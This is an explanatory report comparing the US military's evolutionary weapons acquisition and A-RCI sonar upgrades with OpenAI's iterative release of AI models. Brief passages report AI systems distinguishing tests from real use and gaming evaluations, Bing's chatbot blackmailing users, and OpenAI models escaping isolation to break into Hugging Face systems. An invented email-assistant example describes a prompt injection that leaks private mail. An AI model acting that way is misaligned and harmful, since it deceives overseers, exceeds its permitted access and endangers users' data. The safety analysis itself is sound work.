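# What evolutionary weapons acquisition teaches about iterative deployment as a safety strategy

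## How the Pentagon came to buy weapons in steps

Evolutionary acquisition means buying a weapon in successive usable versions instead of waiting for a complete one. Troops get an early version, and their experience with it shapes the next. The US Department of Defense made this its preferred strategy in October 2000 and rewrote the rules for it in May 2003. Some AI developers, OpenAI above all, defend a similar practice called iterative deployment, in which a company releases successive AI models to real users and draws on what it learns to make later models safer. The Pentagon has been trying evolutionary acquisition for a quarter of a century under review by public auditors, so its record offers evidence on when learning by release works and when it fails.

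### Waiting for the complete weapon

The older method is single-step acquisition, in which the buyer develops a weapon to its full capability before fielding any version (giving it to the forces that will use it). O'Rourke (2006) explained to Congress in *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs* that the Pentagon first defined a specific performance requirement, then worked on a design meant to meet 100 percent of it on first deployment. This usually took more than ten years for something as complex as an aircraft or a ship.

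The most common complaint was that weapons took too long to arrive. *Spiral Development and Evolutionary Acquisition* (Hansen, Foreman and colleagues, 2001) describes a chart that officials showed at a September 2000 workshop, on which the average time from program start to the first usable delivery was approaching a decade. Electronics became obsolete faster than that. By the 1990s a commercial chip stayed on the market for two to five years, while a large weapon took about ten years to develop and then had to serve for thirty, according to *Evolutionary Acquisition* (Lorell, Lowell and Younossi, 2006), a monograph from RAND, a research institute that works for the Air Force. Before the F-22 fighter first flew in 1997, an Air Force study concluded that hundreds of its planned electronic parts were already obsolete or soon would be.

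Requirements also became outdated. Officials fixed them at the start, often before anyone knew which technologies would work, and testers later checked the finished weapon against that original document even if the need had changed. Planners had to estimate costs over forty or more years of service from the same limited knowledge, and their estimates were poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, calculated in *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) that large programs begun in the 1970s had exceeded their development estimates by 30 percent, or $13 billion in 2005 dollars. Overruns were much the same in later decades, through roughly eleven revisions of acquisition policy between 1971 and 2005.

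### The vocabulary, with an invented drone

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that a patrol can launch by hand. It should stay up for six hours, see at night and keep working when an enemy jams its radio. Under single-step acquisition no soldier gets one until it can do all of that.

Under evolutionary acquisition, the buyer gets the drone in increments. An increment is a version of a weapon that the buyer develops, tests and fields as a step towards fuller capability. The first might fly for two hours, by day, with an ordinary radio. That is well short of the goal, but a patrol can use it to look over a hill.

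In *incremental development*, the Army knows its final requirements at the start and divides them among the steps (the night camera in the second increment, the better radio in the third). In *spiral development*, it doesn't know the final requirements at the start and sets them along the way, based on user feedback and maturing technology. For example, it may know at first only that patrols need to see further. After some months, soldiers report that they rarely fly for more than an hour but that the motor's whine gives away their position. The Army then adds a quiet motor to the second increment and drops the requirement for six-hour endurance.

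*Operational testing* means testing a weapon under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. For the drone, that means having tired infantry, not the manufacturer's pilots, fly it in wind and dust while someone tries to jam it.

The factory may be turning out drones in quantity while those tests are still running. This overlap between developing or testing a weapon and producing it in quantity is called *concurrency*, and it saves time if the design is sound. But suppose the tests show that a wing hinge cracks after thirty landings. The fix is cheap if the factory has made only a dozen drones, but if it has made four hundred, somebody has to find, recall and repair them all. Repairing or modifying units that have already left the production line is called *retrofit*.

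### Boehm's spiral

The word "spiral" came from software. Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defense contractor TRW, wrote *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (1988) to offer an alternative to two flawed ways of building software. One was to write code first and repair it afterwards, until the repairs made it unmanageable. The other was the "waterfall", in which a team completes the documents for each stage before starting the next, and can end up with thorough specifications for software its users don't want.

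In Boehm's spiral, the team starts each cycle by identifying the objectives, the alternative ways of meeting them and the constraints. It compares the alternatives to find where it is most uncertain, then looks for a cost-effective way to resolve those uncertainties, such as a prototype, a simulation or a questionnaire. The team then decides what to do next based on the risks that remain. Each cycle ends with a review, where everyone with a stake in the product decides whether to commit to the next cycle or stop.

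Boehm gave an example in a later talk, *Spiral Development* (2000). In the early 1980s, a government customer's contract with TRW required an information system for more than a thousand users to respond in under one second. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the architects found that this would take more than 25 linked minicomputers and nearly $100 million. A prototype of the user interface, built only after that, showed that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A four-second system cost $30 million.

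That lesson came from a prototype, before anyone depended on the system, which matters for what the Pentagon later did with the idea. Boehm's 1988 article uses a separate term, "evolutionary development", for growing a working product release by release, guided by operational experience. He saw its appeal for users who cannot describe what they want until they see it, but he found it hard to distinguish from writing code and fixing it later. He also thought it relied on an often unrealistic assumption that the users' own systems would stay flexible. He warned that temporary work-arounds tend to become fixed constraints. In his example, the developers offer equipment codes that are easier to understand, but the users have to decline because a committee has just made the old ones the company standard. This is usually called lock-in, meaning that an early design choice has become too hard to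 reverse.

The Pentagon combined the two ideas. Under its 2000 policy, spirals were cycles of work within one version of a weapon, and Hansen and colleagues noted that the department did not typically expect to field each spiral. By 2003 the official definition of spiral development covered work across successive versions, and users' feedback helped set the requirements for later ones. The department was then using the name of the practice Boehm recommended for something close to the one he had reservations about.

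Boehm thought the spiral model could work for hardware, though he expected it to be most useful for software. A developer can replace last year's program with a download, but a military that buys improved tanks still has last year's tanks to maintain. Program managers told RAND that they expected evolutionary acquisition to leave many variants of the same system in service, which would complicate supply and support, and that someone would have to plan to update, retrofit or dispose of the early ones. Johnson and Johnson (2002), in *The Promise and Perils of Spiral Acquisition*, advised managers to expect this from the outset. For example, a program might wire its first aircraft for a processor that did not yet exist and plan to bring those aircraft back for the upgrade.

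### The policies of 2000 and 2003

Some Pentagon officials had urged an early form of buying in steps since the late 1960s. Under "preplanned product improvement", designers leave room for upgrades they have already specified. In the 1990s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency went further with two surveillance drones, Global Hawk and DarkStar. It built demonstrators without a complete statement of requirements and used field trials to learn what they were good for. Senior officials wanted some of that freedom for ordinary programs. In 1998 Jack Gansler, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, began a set of reviews that led in October 2000 to a new edition of the "5000 series", the documents that govern how the department buys weapons.

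The 2000 text divided a weapon's final capability into two or more "blocks", the first of which was usable on its own. Planners could define all the later blocks at the start or leave them undefined. O'Rourke described the core idea as quickly building a first version that met, say, 50 to 60 percent of the requirement, instead of trying for 100 percent.

Managers could not agree on what terms such as "spiral development" meant. The Department of Defense circulated official definitions in April 2002, cancelled its 2000 acquisition documents later that year and issued replacements in May 2003. This report uses the definitions of incremental and spiral development from one of those replacements, *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2003). A companion directive named spiral development as the preferred process.

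Under the 2003 rules, each increment was almost a separate program, with its own targets for cost, schedule and performance and its own decisions to start development and production. Early production had to be small, just enough to supply operational testers and get the factory working. A major program that planned to build more than 10 percent of its total at this stage had to explain why, and full-rate production had to wait until initial operational testing was complete. The rules therefore allowed limited concurrency. They also encouraged engineers to prepare the technology for later increments while the department was still buying earlier ones.

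The policy also required that somebody demonstrate a technology in a relevant environment, and preferably an operational one, before a program built it into a product. Otherwise, the program had to use a mature alternative. Delivering new technology to troops faster depended on this rule, because engineers can't schedule a discovery the way they can schedule the assembly of things that work. If the first version of the invented drone includes an unproven jam-resistant radio, no patrol gets the drone until the radio works, and the program is effectively single-step again. The advocates whom RAND describes also wanted the requirements for each increment settled, and its money budgeted, before full development began. Even in a spiral program, only the requirements for later versions were supposed to stay open.

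The 2003 rules required demonstrations to establish that a technology worked before it was fielded, and did not treat fielding as a way to find that out. Soldiers' experience in the field would then show whether the technology was useful and what they needed next.

### What the programs did

GAO examined 23 major programs that were approved to start development between October 2000 and December 2004. By December 2005, ten of them were expected to cost over 30 percent more to develop than planned or to make their first usable delivery at least a year late. The expected development cost of all 23 had risen from about $83 billion to over $106 billion, and the average wait for a first capability had grown from 77 months to 88.

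GAO blamed the way officials had carried out the policy. Nearly 80 percent of the programs had skipped the first decision review. Of the 18 programs with usable data, 13 had entered development with some critical technologies immature. The Army's Future Combat System, one of the largest programs, started with 19 percent of its critical technologies mature. A Pentagon official responsible for checking maturity told the auditors that his office generally accepted immature technologies if the program had a plan to mature them.

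GAO also studied nine of the programs closely to see whether they were evolutionary. Only the Small Diameter Bomb met every criterion. Officials had claimed an evolutionary approach for five others, but GAO could not find one in practice. They had never chosen that approach for the remaining three. The table shows how much the estimated cost and length of development had grown for all nine as of December 2005.

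| Program | Cost growth | Schedule growth |
|---|---|---|
| Small Diameter Bomb | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft | 0% | 0% |
| E-2 Advanced Hawkeye | 5% | 0% |
| Multi-Platform Radar | 0% | Undetermined |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 23% |
| Aerial Common Sensor | 45% | 36% |
| Future Combat System | 48% | 53% |
| Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle | 61% | 70% |
| Global Hawk | 166% | Undetermined |

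The top row is weak evidence for the theory, because the Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft reported the same figures even though it had entered development with none of its critical technologies mature. Many of the 23 programs were also at an early stage, when a zero means little. GAO left out space, ships and missile defense, though missile defense was one of the most prominent programs to adopt the new approach. GAO's figures cover only cost and schedule, so they can't show whether early use exposed faults that testing had missed.

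Other observers saw the same gap between label and practice. Johnson and Johnson warned in 2002 that "spiral development" might become little more than a buzz phrase, and noted that few people could name a place where they had seen it done. RAND followed five young space and missile-defense programs and found that many of those that began with spiral development were drifting towards incremental development, or towards something like a single-step program with planned upgrades. Managers said that politicians, requirements officials and cost analysts kept pressing them for details about the final stages, which a spiral program could not yet provide. That pressure is understandable, since critics of the approach told Congress that it could become irreversibly committed to a program without ever having had a clear idea of where the program was going.

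Many programs called "spiral" are therefore poor tests of whether buying weapons in steps works. Those that overran or failed had often attempted a large leap with unproven technology, which the policy told them to avoid. A fair test needs a modest first version built on mature technology, real users who received it early, and a later version that changed because of what they reported.

This only partly excuses the policy, though. GAO traced the failures partly to the rules themselves, which set out good principles without enforceable criteria. In 2003 it had already asked for firm checks at three "knowledge points". Even if the theory is right, a strategy has a practical weakness when large organizations say they are following it and mostly are not.

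### What replaced the 2003 policy

The department reissued the instruction in 2008, in interim form in 2013, and again as *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2015). Spiral development lost its preferred status during these revisions. In a later edition of the governing directive, *The Defense Acquisition System*, evolutionary strategies are still the preferred approach, but incremental development is the preferred way to carry them out.

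In January 2020 the department stopped trying to fit everything into one process and adopted the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, which offers several pathways. These include a "middle tier" for prototypes and equipment that can reach the field within about five years, and a software pathway built around frequent releases to users. The framework is still in force, and its current instruction carries a change dated 8 April 2026, according to AFACPO's *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17* (2026), an Air Force notice. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the department's current name.) The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the last change to the middle-tier instruction as November 2024.

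The latest reforms mostly change who makes decisions and how fast. In its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025, the department created Portfolio Acquisition Executives, who each run a group of related programs and can move money between them and quickly adjust a system's features. The Air Force gave its existing program executives the new title on 4 July 2026. Later that month, Edwards (2026) reported in *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* that the Army had given its Portfolio Acquisition Executives the decision on materiel release, the formal ruling that equipment is ready to go to soldiers. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a department-wide instruction on "accelerated mission software" took effect on 8 September and includes procedures for AI-assisted development.

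The 2025 reforms measure a portfolio's performance mainly by the time from an approved need to a working capability in the field, according to GovWin's trade analysis *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*. In the Army, the executives accountable for that time now also decide when equipment is ready for release.

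## The argument for releasing AI systems in steps

The Pentagon's 2003 rules required engineers to show that a technology worked before troops received it. By contrast, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues in its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* that laboratory work cannot reveal everything that makes an AI system dangerous, so developers also have to learn from real use.

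### Two pictures of progress

OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, from systems that solve toy problems to ones that change the world. It calls this a "discontinuous" world. If progress works that way, today's models are a poor guide to AGI, and developers can only practice for it by treating weak models with far more caution than their abilities seem to warrant.

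OpenAI now views AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In this "continuous" world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so OpenAI concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It made a similar case in a 2023 statement, which Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* quotes. The company hoped that releasing weaker systems first would avoid situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right".

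The argument depends on how smooth progress is. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts five OpenAI releases between GPT-3 and the research tool Deep Research that could each be considered a jump in capability. He worries most about a future jump where existing safety methods stop working just as greater capability makes their failure more dangerous. He thinks the two are likely to happen together, because the added capability is one reason the methods would fail. He still supports releasing models in steps for now, with proper precautions.

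OpenAI cautioned that lessons from earlier models and other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also expected that some models might become too risky to release in the usual way. It might then test them in secure settings, deploy them in constrained environments, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the AI had developed. It held that the best time to act is before a risk fully materializes, which means developers cannot always wait for evidence from use.

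### GPT-2 and the dispute over its history

The statement cites OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older, more cautious approach. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 as a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs. The company withheld the full model and its source code, citing the danger of malicious use, and gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging release. OpenAI later released a partial version and, some months after that, the whole model, but the widespread misuse that had been feared did not follow.

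This was a staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to one AI model. Iterative deployment involves a series of models. A staged release resembles the small first batch of a weapon that goes to operational testers before production speeds up, while iterative deployment resembles the series of increments.

OpenAI's 2025 statement attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the discontinuous view, which expects AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in deciding how to release the model, accused OpenAI of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that none of the caution rested on the discontinuous view, and that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was entirely consistent with iterative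 deployment and foreshadowed it.

Brundage praised most of the statement, but he was concerned that this passage put the burden of proof on people who raise a danger. As he read it, they must produce overwhelming evidence that the danger is imminent, or the company will "just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

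The passage has two versions. In the one Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI called such caution "disproportionate" and wrote that it "didn't release" GPT-2. In the other, OpenAI called the caution "outsized" and wrote that it "initially didn't release" the model. The word "initially" makes this version more accurate, but OpenAI still attributed the decision to the discontinuous view.

Brundage's account of what happened is more convincing. OpenAI held GPT-2 back, released part of it, watched, and then released the rest, which is roughly what defenders of iterative deployment recommend. But this is weak evidence that the method works, because the staged release turned up no serious fault and so can't show whether OpenAI would have caught one in time. The harmless outcome doesn't prove that the caution was foolish either, since, as Mowshowitz points out, nobody knew in advance how the model would affect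 the world.

### Models that a developer can and cannot take back

In 2019, critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately so that anyone could copy it. Mowshowitz answers that the point of releasing a model in steps is to test whether it is harmless "while still being able to turn the damn thing off".

A developer can change or withdraw a *hosted model* after release, because users reach it through the developer's servers. With an *open-weight model*, the developer publishes the parameters (the numbers set during training), and nobody can recall the copies. Mowshowitz thinks a developer can responsibly move much faster with hosted models, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

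A developer can still release open-weight models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, by holding back the strongest version while people try a weaker one. But it cannot undo a release once the weights are public. OpenAI advised developers who share weights to consider how a malicious party could modify the model, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Mowshowitz adds that developers should not currently expect their safeguards to survive such changes. If a fault comes to light after an open-weight release, the developer can use what it learns in its next model, but the faulty model stays in circulation.

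The developer of a hosted model can make one change that reaches every user, while the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has copies. Weapons fall somewhere between these two cases. An army has to retrofit faulty drones one by one, but it owns them and knows roughly where they are. Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo what people have already done with it, and competitors may have copied some of its abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

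### Three claims that often run together

OpenAI argues that iterative deployment improves its understanding of safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and puts the benefits of AI into people's hands. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a company might learn a great deal from a release that the public had no time to adjust to.

The claim about society depends on the time between releases. Astral Codex Ten argued in 2023 that a developer who took gradualism seriously would release one system, then wait to release another until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from the first. OpenAI, however, had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. One possible reply the essay considers is that a careful developer with a two-year lead over less careful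 ones may do better to slow down later, when researchers can study more dangerous systems, than to use up that lead on harmless chatbots. But Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone could keep such a lead, since competitors had matched OpenAI's earlier models within months.

OpenAI's more recent version of the claim includes a time limit. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its October 2026 policy paper, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give the people who protect computer networks an advantage that may be temporary. OpenAI wants them to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available to attackers, and early access helps only if they finish by then.

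Getting benefits to people sooner is a reason to release a model, but it isn't evidence that the release is safe. Mowshowitz believes OpenAI's practice of releasing models in steps is mainly a business decision, which the safety case currently supports more or less by coincidence. If he's right, the commercial reason to release will remain even if the safety reason disappears.

The weapons record bears mainly on whether developers learn. Military testers and auditors have documented in detail whether builders discover faults through use and correct them before they have built too many units. Delivering a weapon to troops sooner does not make it safe. Armed forces write new tactics and training courses around a weapon, but this is only a loose parallel to society adapting to AI, because soldiers, unlike the public, are trained users under orders.

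### Five premises

For release to make later models safer by teaching developers, five things have to be true:

1. Use exposes faults that tests miss.
2. Dangerous faults show themselves in mild or frequent forms first.
3. Developers can correct faults before they do much harm.
4. Lessons carry over to the next version.
5. The developer will hold back when the evidence is bad.

Suppose a company releases a model that reads and answers people's email, and its testers have found nothing wrong. In the first week, a user discovers that a sentence hidden in an incoming message can make the model forward private emails to a stranger. The leak exposes a few emails rather than a hospital's entire archive. Because the model runs on the company's servers, engineers block the trick by evening. They also train the next model to ignore hidden instructions, and the training still works even though that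 model can also pay bills. If it had not worked, the managers would have delayed the launch, even though a competitor was about to release something similar. Had any of these things gone differently, the company would have learned less from the release, or learned it too late.

There is good reason to think that tests miss some faults. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. But this supports only the half of the premise that concerns testing. Ordinary users may miss the same fault, particularly if it appears only in unusual circumstances or nobody is looking for it.

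The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could think of no other engineering field in which people made a product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. But after an aircraft crash, other people are still alive to investigate it, and most software bugs are minor. His comparison therefore depends on failures being survivable and fairly frequent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, objects that the most dangerous faults may not show up first in survivable failures.

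People also have to take mild warnings seriously. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bing's chatbot tried to blackmail its users in early 2023 and everyone laughed it off. The essay presents, without endorsing, one argument for moving quickly, which is that a more frightening incident would bring a serious response, and that it would be better for this to happen years rather than months before AI becomes extremely dangerous.

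Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. He described OpenAI's approach as experimenting on the public. This objection is strongest when the harm is immediate or the developer has published the model's weights.

OpenAI has its own doubts about whether lessons carry over. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to argue for the safety of AI models as rigorously as engineers do in aviation or nuclear power. If each level brings new kinds of behavior, experience with the previous level is a weaker guide than the continuous view suggests.

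Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment can work well only if developers use it partly to decide when to stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, contains a rule of this kind. The company will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and for a "Critical" model it also requires safeguards during development. Company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations of an internal safety group, with oversight from a board committee. According to a summary by Mowshowitz (2026), by September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was promising in *An Alien Mind* that the company would withhold further scaling as needed, and he added that OpenAI could not manage the problem alone.

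### Frequent releases and small changes

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. Small changes make it easier to trace a new fault to its cause and more likely that lessons from earlier releases still apply. Trager doubted that OpenAI could meet this condition, because some of its systems might differ significantly from anything it had deployed before. He was not quite convinced by the company's argument that each system would have much the same impact as the last.

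OpenAI now releases models often. Its own list has GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A week leaves little time to learn from users. There are also fewer steps than releases, since some of these models mainly make existing abilities cheaper. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as coming close to Astra, its strongest GPT-6 model, at a fifth of the price.

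The changes between releases are not always small. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and had released Astra by 4 September, ten weeks later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, its highest danger threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

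### A developer that planned to skip the steps

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. The company planned to take a "straight shot", building an AI far more capable than any human without selling weaker ones first. When Patel asked him in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, he answered "maybe".

He saw merit in the plan because companies that sell products enter a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them. But he also argued that people cannot understand powerful AI by reading essays about it and have to see it working. He said he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might change his company's plans. He thought that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the open question was what to release first.

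Sutskever's change of mind gives more support to the claim that society adapts than to the claim that developers learn, since Patel, not Sutskever, argued in the interview that use exposes faults. Sutskever's point about the market also gives reason to doubt that a developer will hold back, because a company that releases products to learn from them has to compete while it learns.

### Release practice in late 2026

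On the podcast *Scaling Laws* in January 2026, Frazier and the guest, Ziad Reslan of OpenAI's product policy staff, still presented iterative deployment as the company's approach (Frazier and Reslan 2026). During that year, OpenAI combined it with staged release for its strongest models, much as the reservations it expressed in 2025 had suggested it might.

Some of the pressure to release GPT-5.6 in steps came from the government. OpenAI staggered the rollout at the Trump administration's request, and customers needed government clearance for early access (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a broad release within weeks and said such vetting should not become the long-term default.

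In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safeguards. On 1 September it announced that the public would get the model soon, but that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity features (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work by misclassifying it as misuse, and acknowledged that the limits would also hinder some people trying to defend their own systems. The model was out three days later (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). At the end of the month, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model over safety concerns (Otago Daily Times, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*).

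Restricting access in this way limits the harm a fault can do, but the developer also learns less, because a few selected testers will not try everything that millions of strangers would.

OpenAI now also treats the period before release as dangerous. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Earlier that year, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this.

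OpenAI's August statement on slowing down, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited two developments, that break-in and the early signs of Astra's abilities. Both came to light through internal testing, not public use. That year the company also paused some training and began drafting safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks).

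## Faults found through use

Using a product can make it safer only if users run into faults that testers missed and someone who can fix those faults learns about them.

### From fault to repair

For a developer to learn from a fault in the field, the fault must occur, someone must notice it, and a report must reach the developer. Engineers must then find the cause and repair it, and the repair must reach users.

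Any step between a fault appearing and its being fixed can fail. Suppose the hypothetical drone's video freezes whenever a nearby truck transmits on its radio. A soldier may see this a dozen times and blame the weather. If she suspects the drone, she may tell her sergeant, who may not tell the manufacturer. The engineers have no army truck to test with, so they need a recording from the field to reproduce the fault. Once they have written new software, someone still has to take it to every outpost.

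The delays add up, and every drone in service is at risk until its own repair arrives. Suppose the fault crashes one drone every five days. Soldiers take two weeks to see a pattern, and the later steps can't begin until they do. The report then takes a week to arrive, the engineers need another week, and delivery takes four. The Army loses about eleven drones in those eight weeks. Halving the engineers' time would save less than one drone, while halving the delivery time would save about three.

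### A sonar built to change every year

By the mid-1990s, foreign submarines had become so quiet that the US Navy was losing its advantage in detecting them. According to *The A-RCI Process* (Johnson, 2004), the usual response would have been a multibillion-dollar development program lasting twelve years or more. The Navy could not afford one. Johnson, a manager in its submarine program, helped lead a cheaper effort called Acoustic Rapid COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) Insertion, or A-RCI, which replaced custom military processors with ordinary commercial ones.

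*Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion* (Boudreau, 2006) explains how the program worked, drawing on interviews with participants. The old sonar was one integrated system, and in such systems a small software change can upset seemingly unrelated functions. The Navy divided the sonar into modules and strictly controlled the key interfaces, the fixed rules by which modules exchange data. A software layer called middleware separated the sonar programs from the processors. Engineers could then install faster processors without rewriting the programs, or replace one program without disturbing the rest.

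While the Navy was splitting up the system, crews could view data from the towed array (a line of underwater microphones that a submarine pulls behind it) at only one display station instead of any of several.

The program produced new software every year and chose new processors every two years. Submarines received upgrades between deployments, so each boat got new software about every two years and new processors about every four. According to Johnson, work on one early version began in January 1999, laboratory evaluation ended in July, and a test at sea succeeded in November. Engineers spent December to March integrating the software for USS *Memphis*, which left on an operational mission that summer.

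The Navy's sonar working group had learned from experience that artificial data did little to expose problems, so the process relied heavily on recordings from real encounters. Reviewers first surveyed detection programs from laboratories, companies and other Navy projects. They tried the promising ones on recordings of real submarines, which came from US exercises and naval intelligence. The best went into a complete sonar system, which a separate group tested on more recordings and showed to sailors for comment. That group then took the system to sea, where they also collected data for later tests.

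The technicians who answered trouble calls from submarines also wrote software, so a weakness that one crew reported could lead to a change in a later version. Senior enlisted sonar operators pointed out shortcomings and, for the first time, could see improvements by their next deployment.

The Navy compared operators' performance on the old sonar and on two early versions of A-RCI:

| Measure | Old sonar | 1998 version | 2000 version |
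|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines detected | 23% | 49% | 87% |
| False alarms per run | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| First detection and classification | Baseline | 9 minutes earlier | 27 minutes earlier |
| Time holding contact | Baseline | 10 minutes longer | 25 minutes longer |

These gains are large, and in a preliminary Navy comparison the new system's lifetime cost was also roughly a fifth of the old one's. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from experience at sea, because processors were also getting faster and the Navy had opened the work to small companies and universities. Johnson thought competition was the main cause.

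The program also relied less on releasing unfinished software than its pace suggests. Much of the evidence came from recordings that engineers could replay in a laboratory before any crew depended on the new version. An AI developer could similarly run a new model on old conversations, although the recorded users cannot react to the new model's answers.

### Submarines that crews did not notice

Soon after one submarine received the first phase of A-RCI, its squadron commander reported that the system was unsatisfactory and the submarine was not ready to deploy. The same equipment was working on another submarine without serious problems. Sonar specialists traced the trouble to the operators' training, according to an article for the Naval Submarine League, an association that supports the submarine force.

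Senior operators from across the fleet met in September 1998 to discuss it. A specialist in naval intelligence then used recordings of real encounters to prepare a test of 100 lofargrams, charts that show how the frequencies in underwater sound change over time. Twenty of them contained contacts such as foreign submarines and torpedoes. Nearly 200 qualified operators took the test, and the results showed clear weaknesses in both the crews and their instructors.

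Other researchers studied why analysts ashore, working from tapes, could follow a submarine for much longer than the crew that recorded them had reported. They found that the signals had appeared on the operators' screens, on both old and new equipment. A major cause of the difference was that the operators hadn't recognized them.

No crew could have reported this fault, because a crew doesn't know about the submarines it fails to notice. Somebody had to compare the operators' reports with a recording of what was there. Then, when the next phase of A-RCI arrived on a boat, two-man teams trained its crew for two weeks in port and one week at sea. According to the article, operators' proficiency at least tripled, and the Navy put the new training in place in less than six months.

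The next phase also included a tape recorder, so crews could practice with recordings of real encounters. A crew preparing to deploy could study recordings that another submarine had just brought home.

### Upgrades that outran their tests

The program's managers and supporters describe it favorably. Assessments were more mixed from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is independent of the program and reports to Congress on how weapons perform under realistic conditions.

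In its 2006 review, *Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Insertion for SONAR*, DOT&E agreed that A-RCI was better than the old sonar but found the 2003 version ineffective against diesel submarines and for detecting and avoiding mines. It also had too little data to conclude that each new version was better than the last. Analysis after the tests again showed that targets' signals had been present, and DOT&E judged that operators still lacked the tools or training to detect them better, a problem the Navy had identified eight years earlier.

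The Navy was also sending new versions to sea before finishing their operational tests. Testing of the 2006 version ran from March to December 2008, but the first submarine equipped with it deployed that June, as DOT&E noted in a later review with the same title.

Operational testing of the 2009 version revealed serious faults that earlier development tests had missed. They were in the processing for the wide aperture array, a set of sensors on the hull that had been a main focus of the upgrade. The Navy wrote new software, gave it limited development tests and issued it to submarines without operational testing, according to DOT&E. The test results came too late to influence the 2011 version, because the Navy was issuing software every two years on a fixed schedule. DOT&E had already recommended tying new versions to completed events instead of dates.

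Boudreau saw the conflict from the program's side. Operational tests of a complete sonar, from first detection to the end of a mission, are slow and expensive, and he suggested that not every upgrade needed a full test. His argument has some merit, because crews must use a worse sonar while a better one stays ashore until the paperwork is complete.

Later results were better in some respects. DOT&E reported preliminary evidence that operators detected and classified submarines faster with the 2013 version than with the 2011 one. In June 2018, it judged the 2013 version effective against moderately quiet submarines and suitable for service. But the delays continued. The Navy began installing its 2017 and 2019 versions in August 2019 and November 2020. By its 2022 review, *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)*, DOT&E still didn't have enough data for even a preliminary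 assessment of either. The Navy had cancelled one test because it needed the submarine for something more important.

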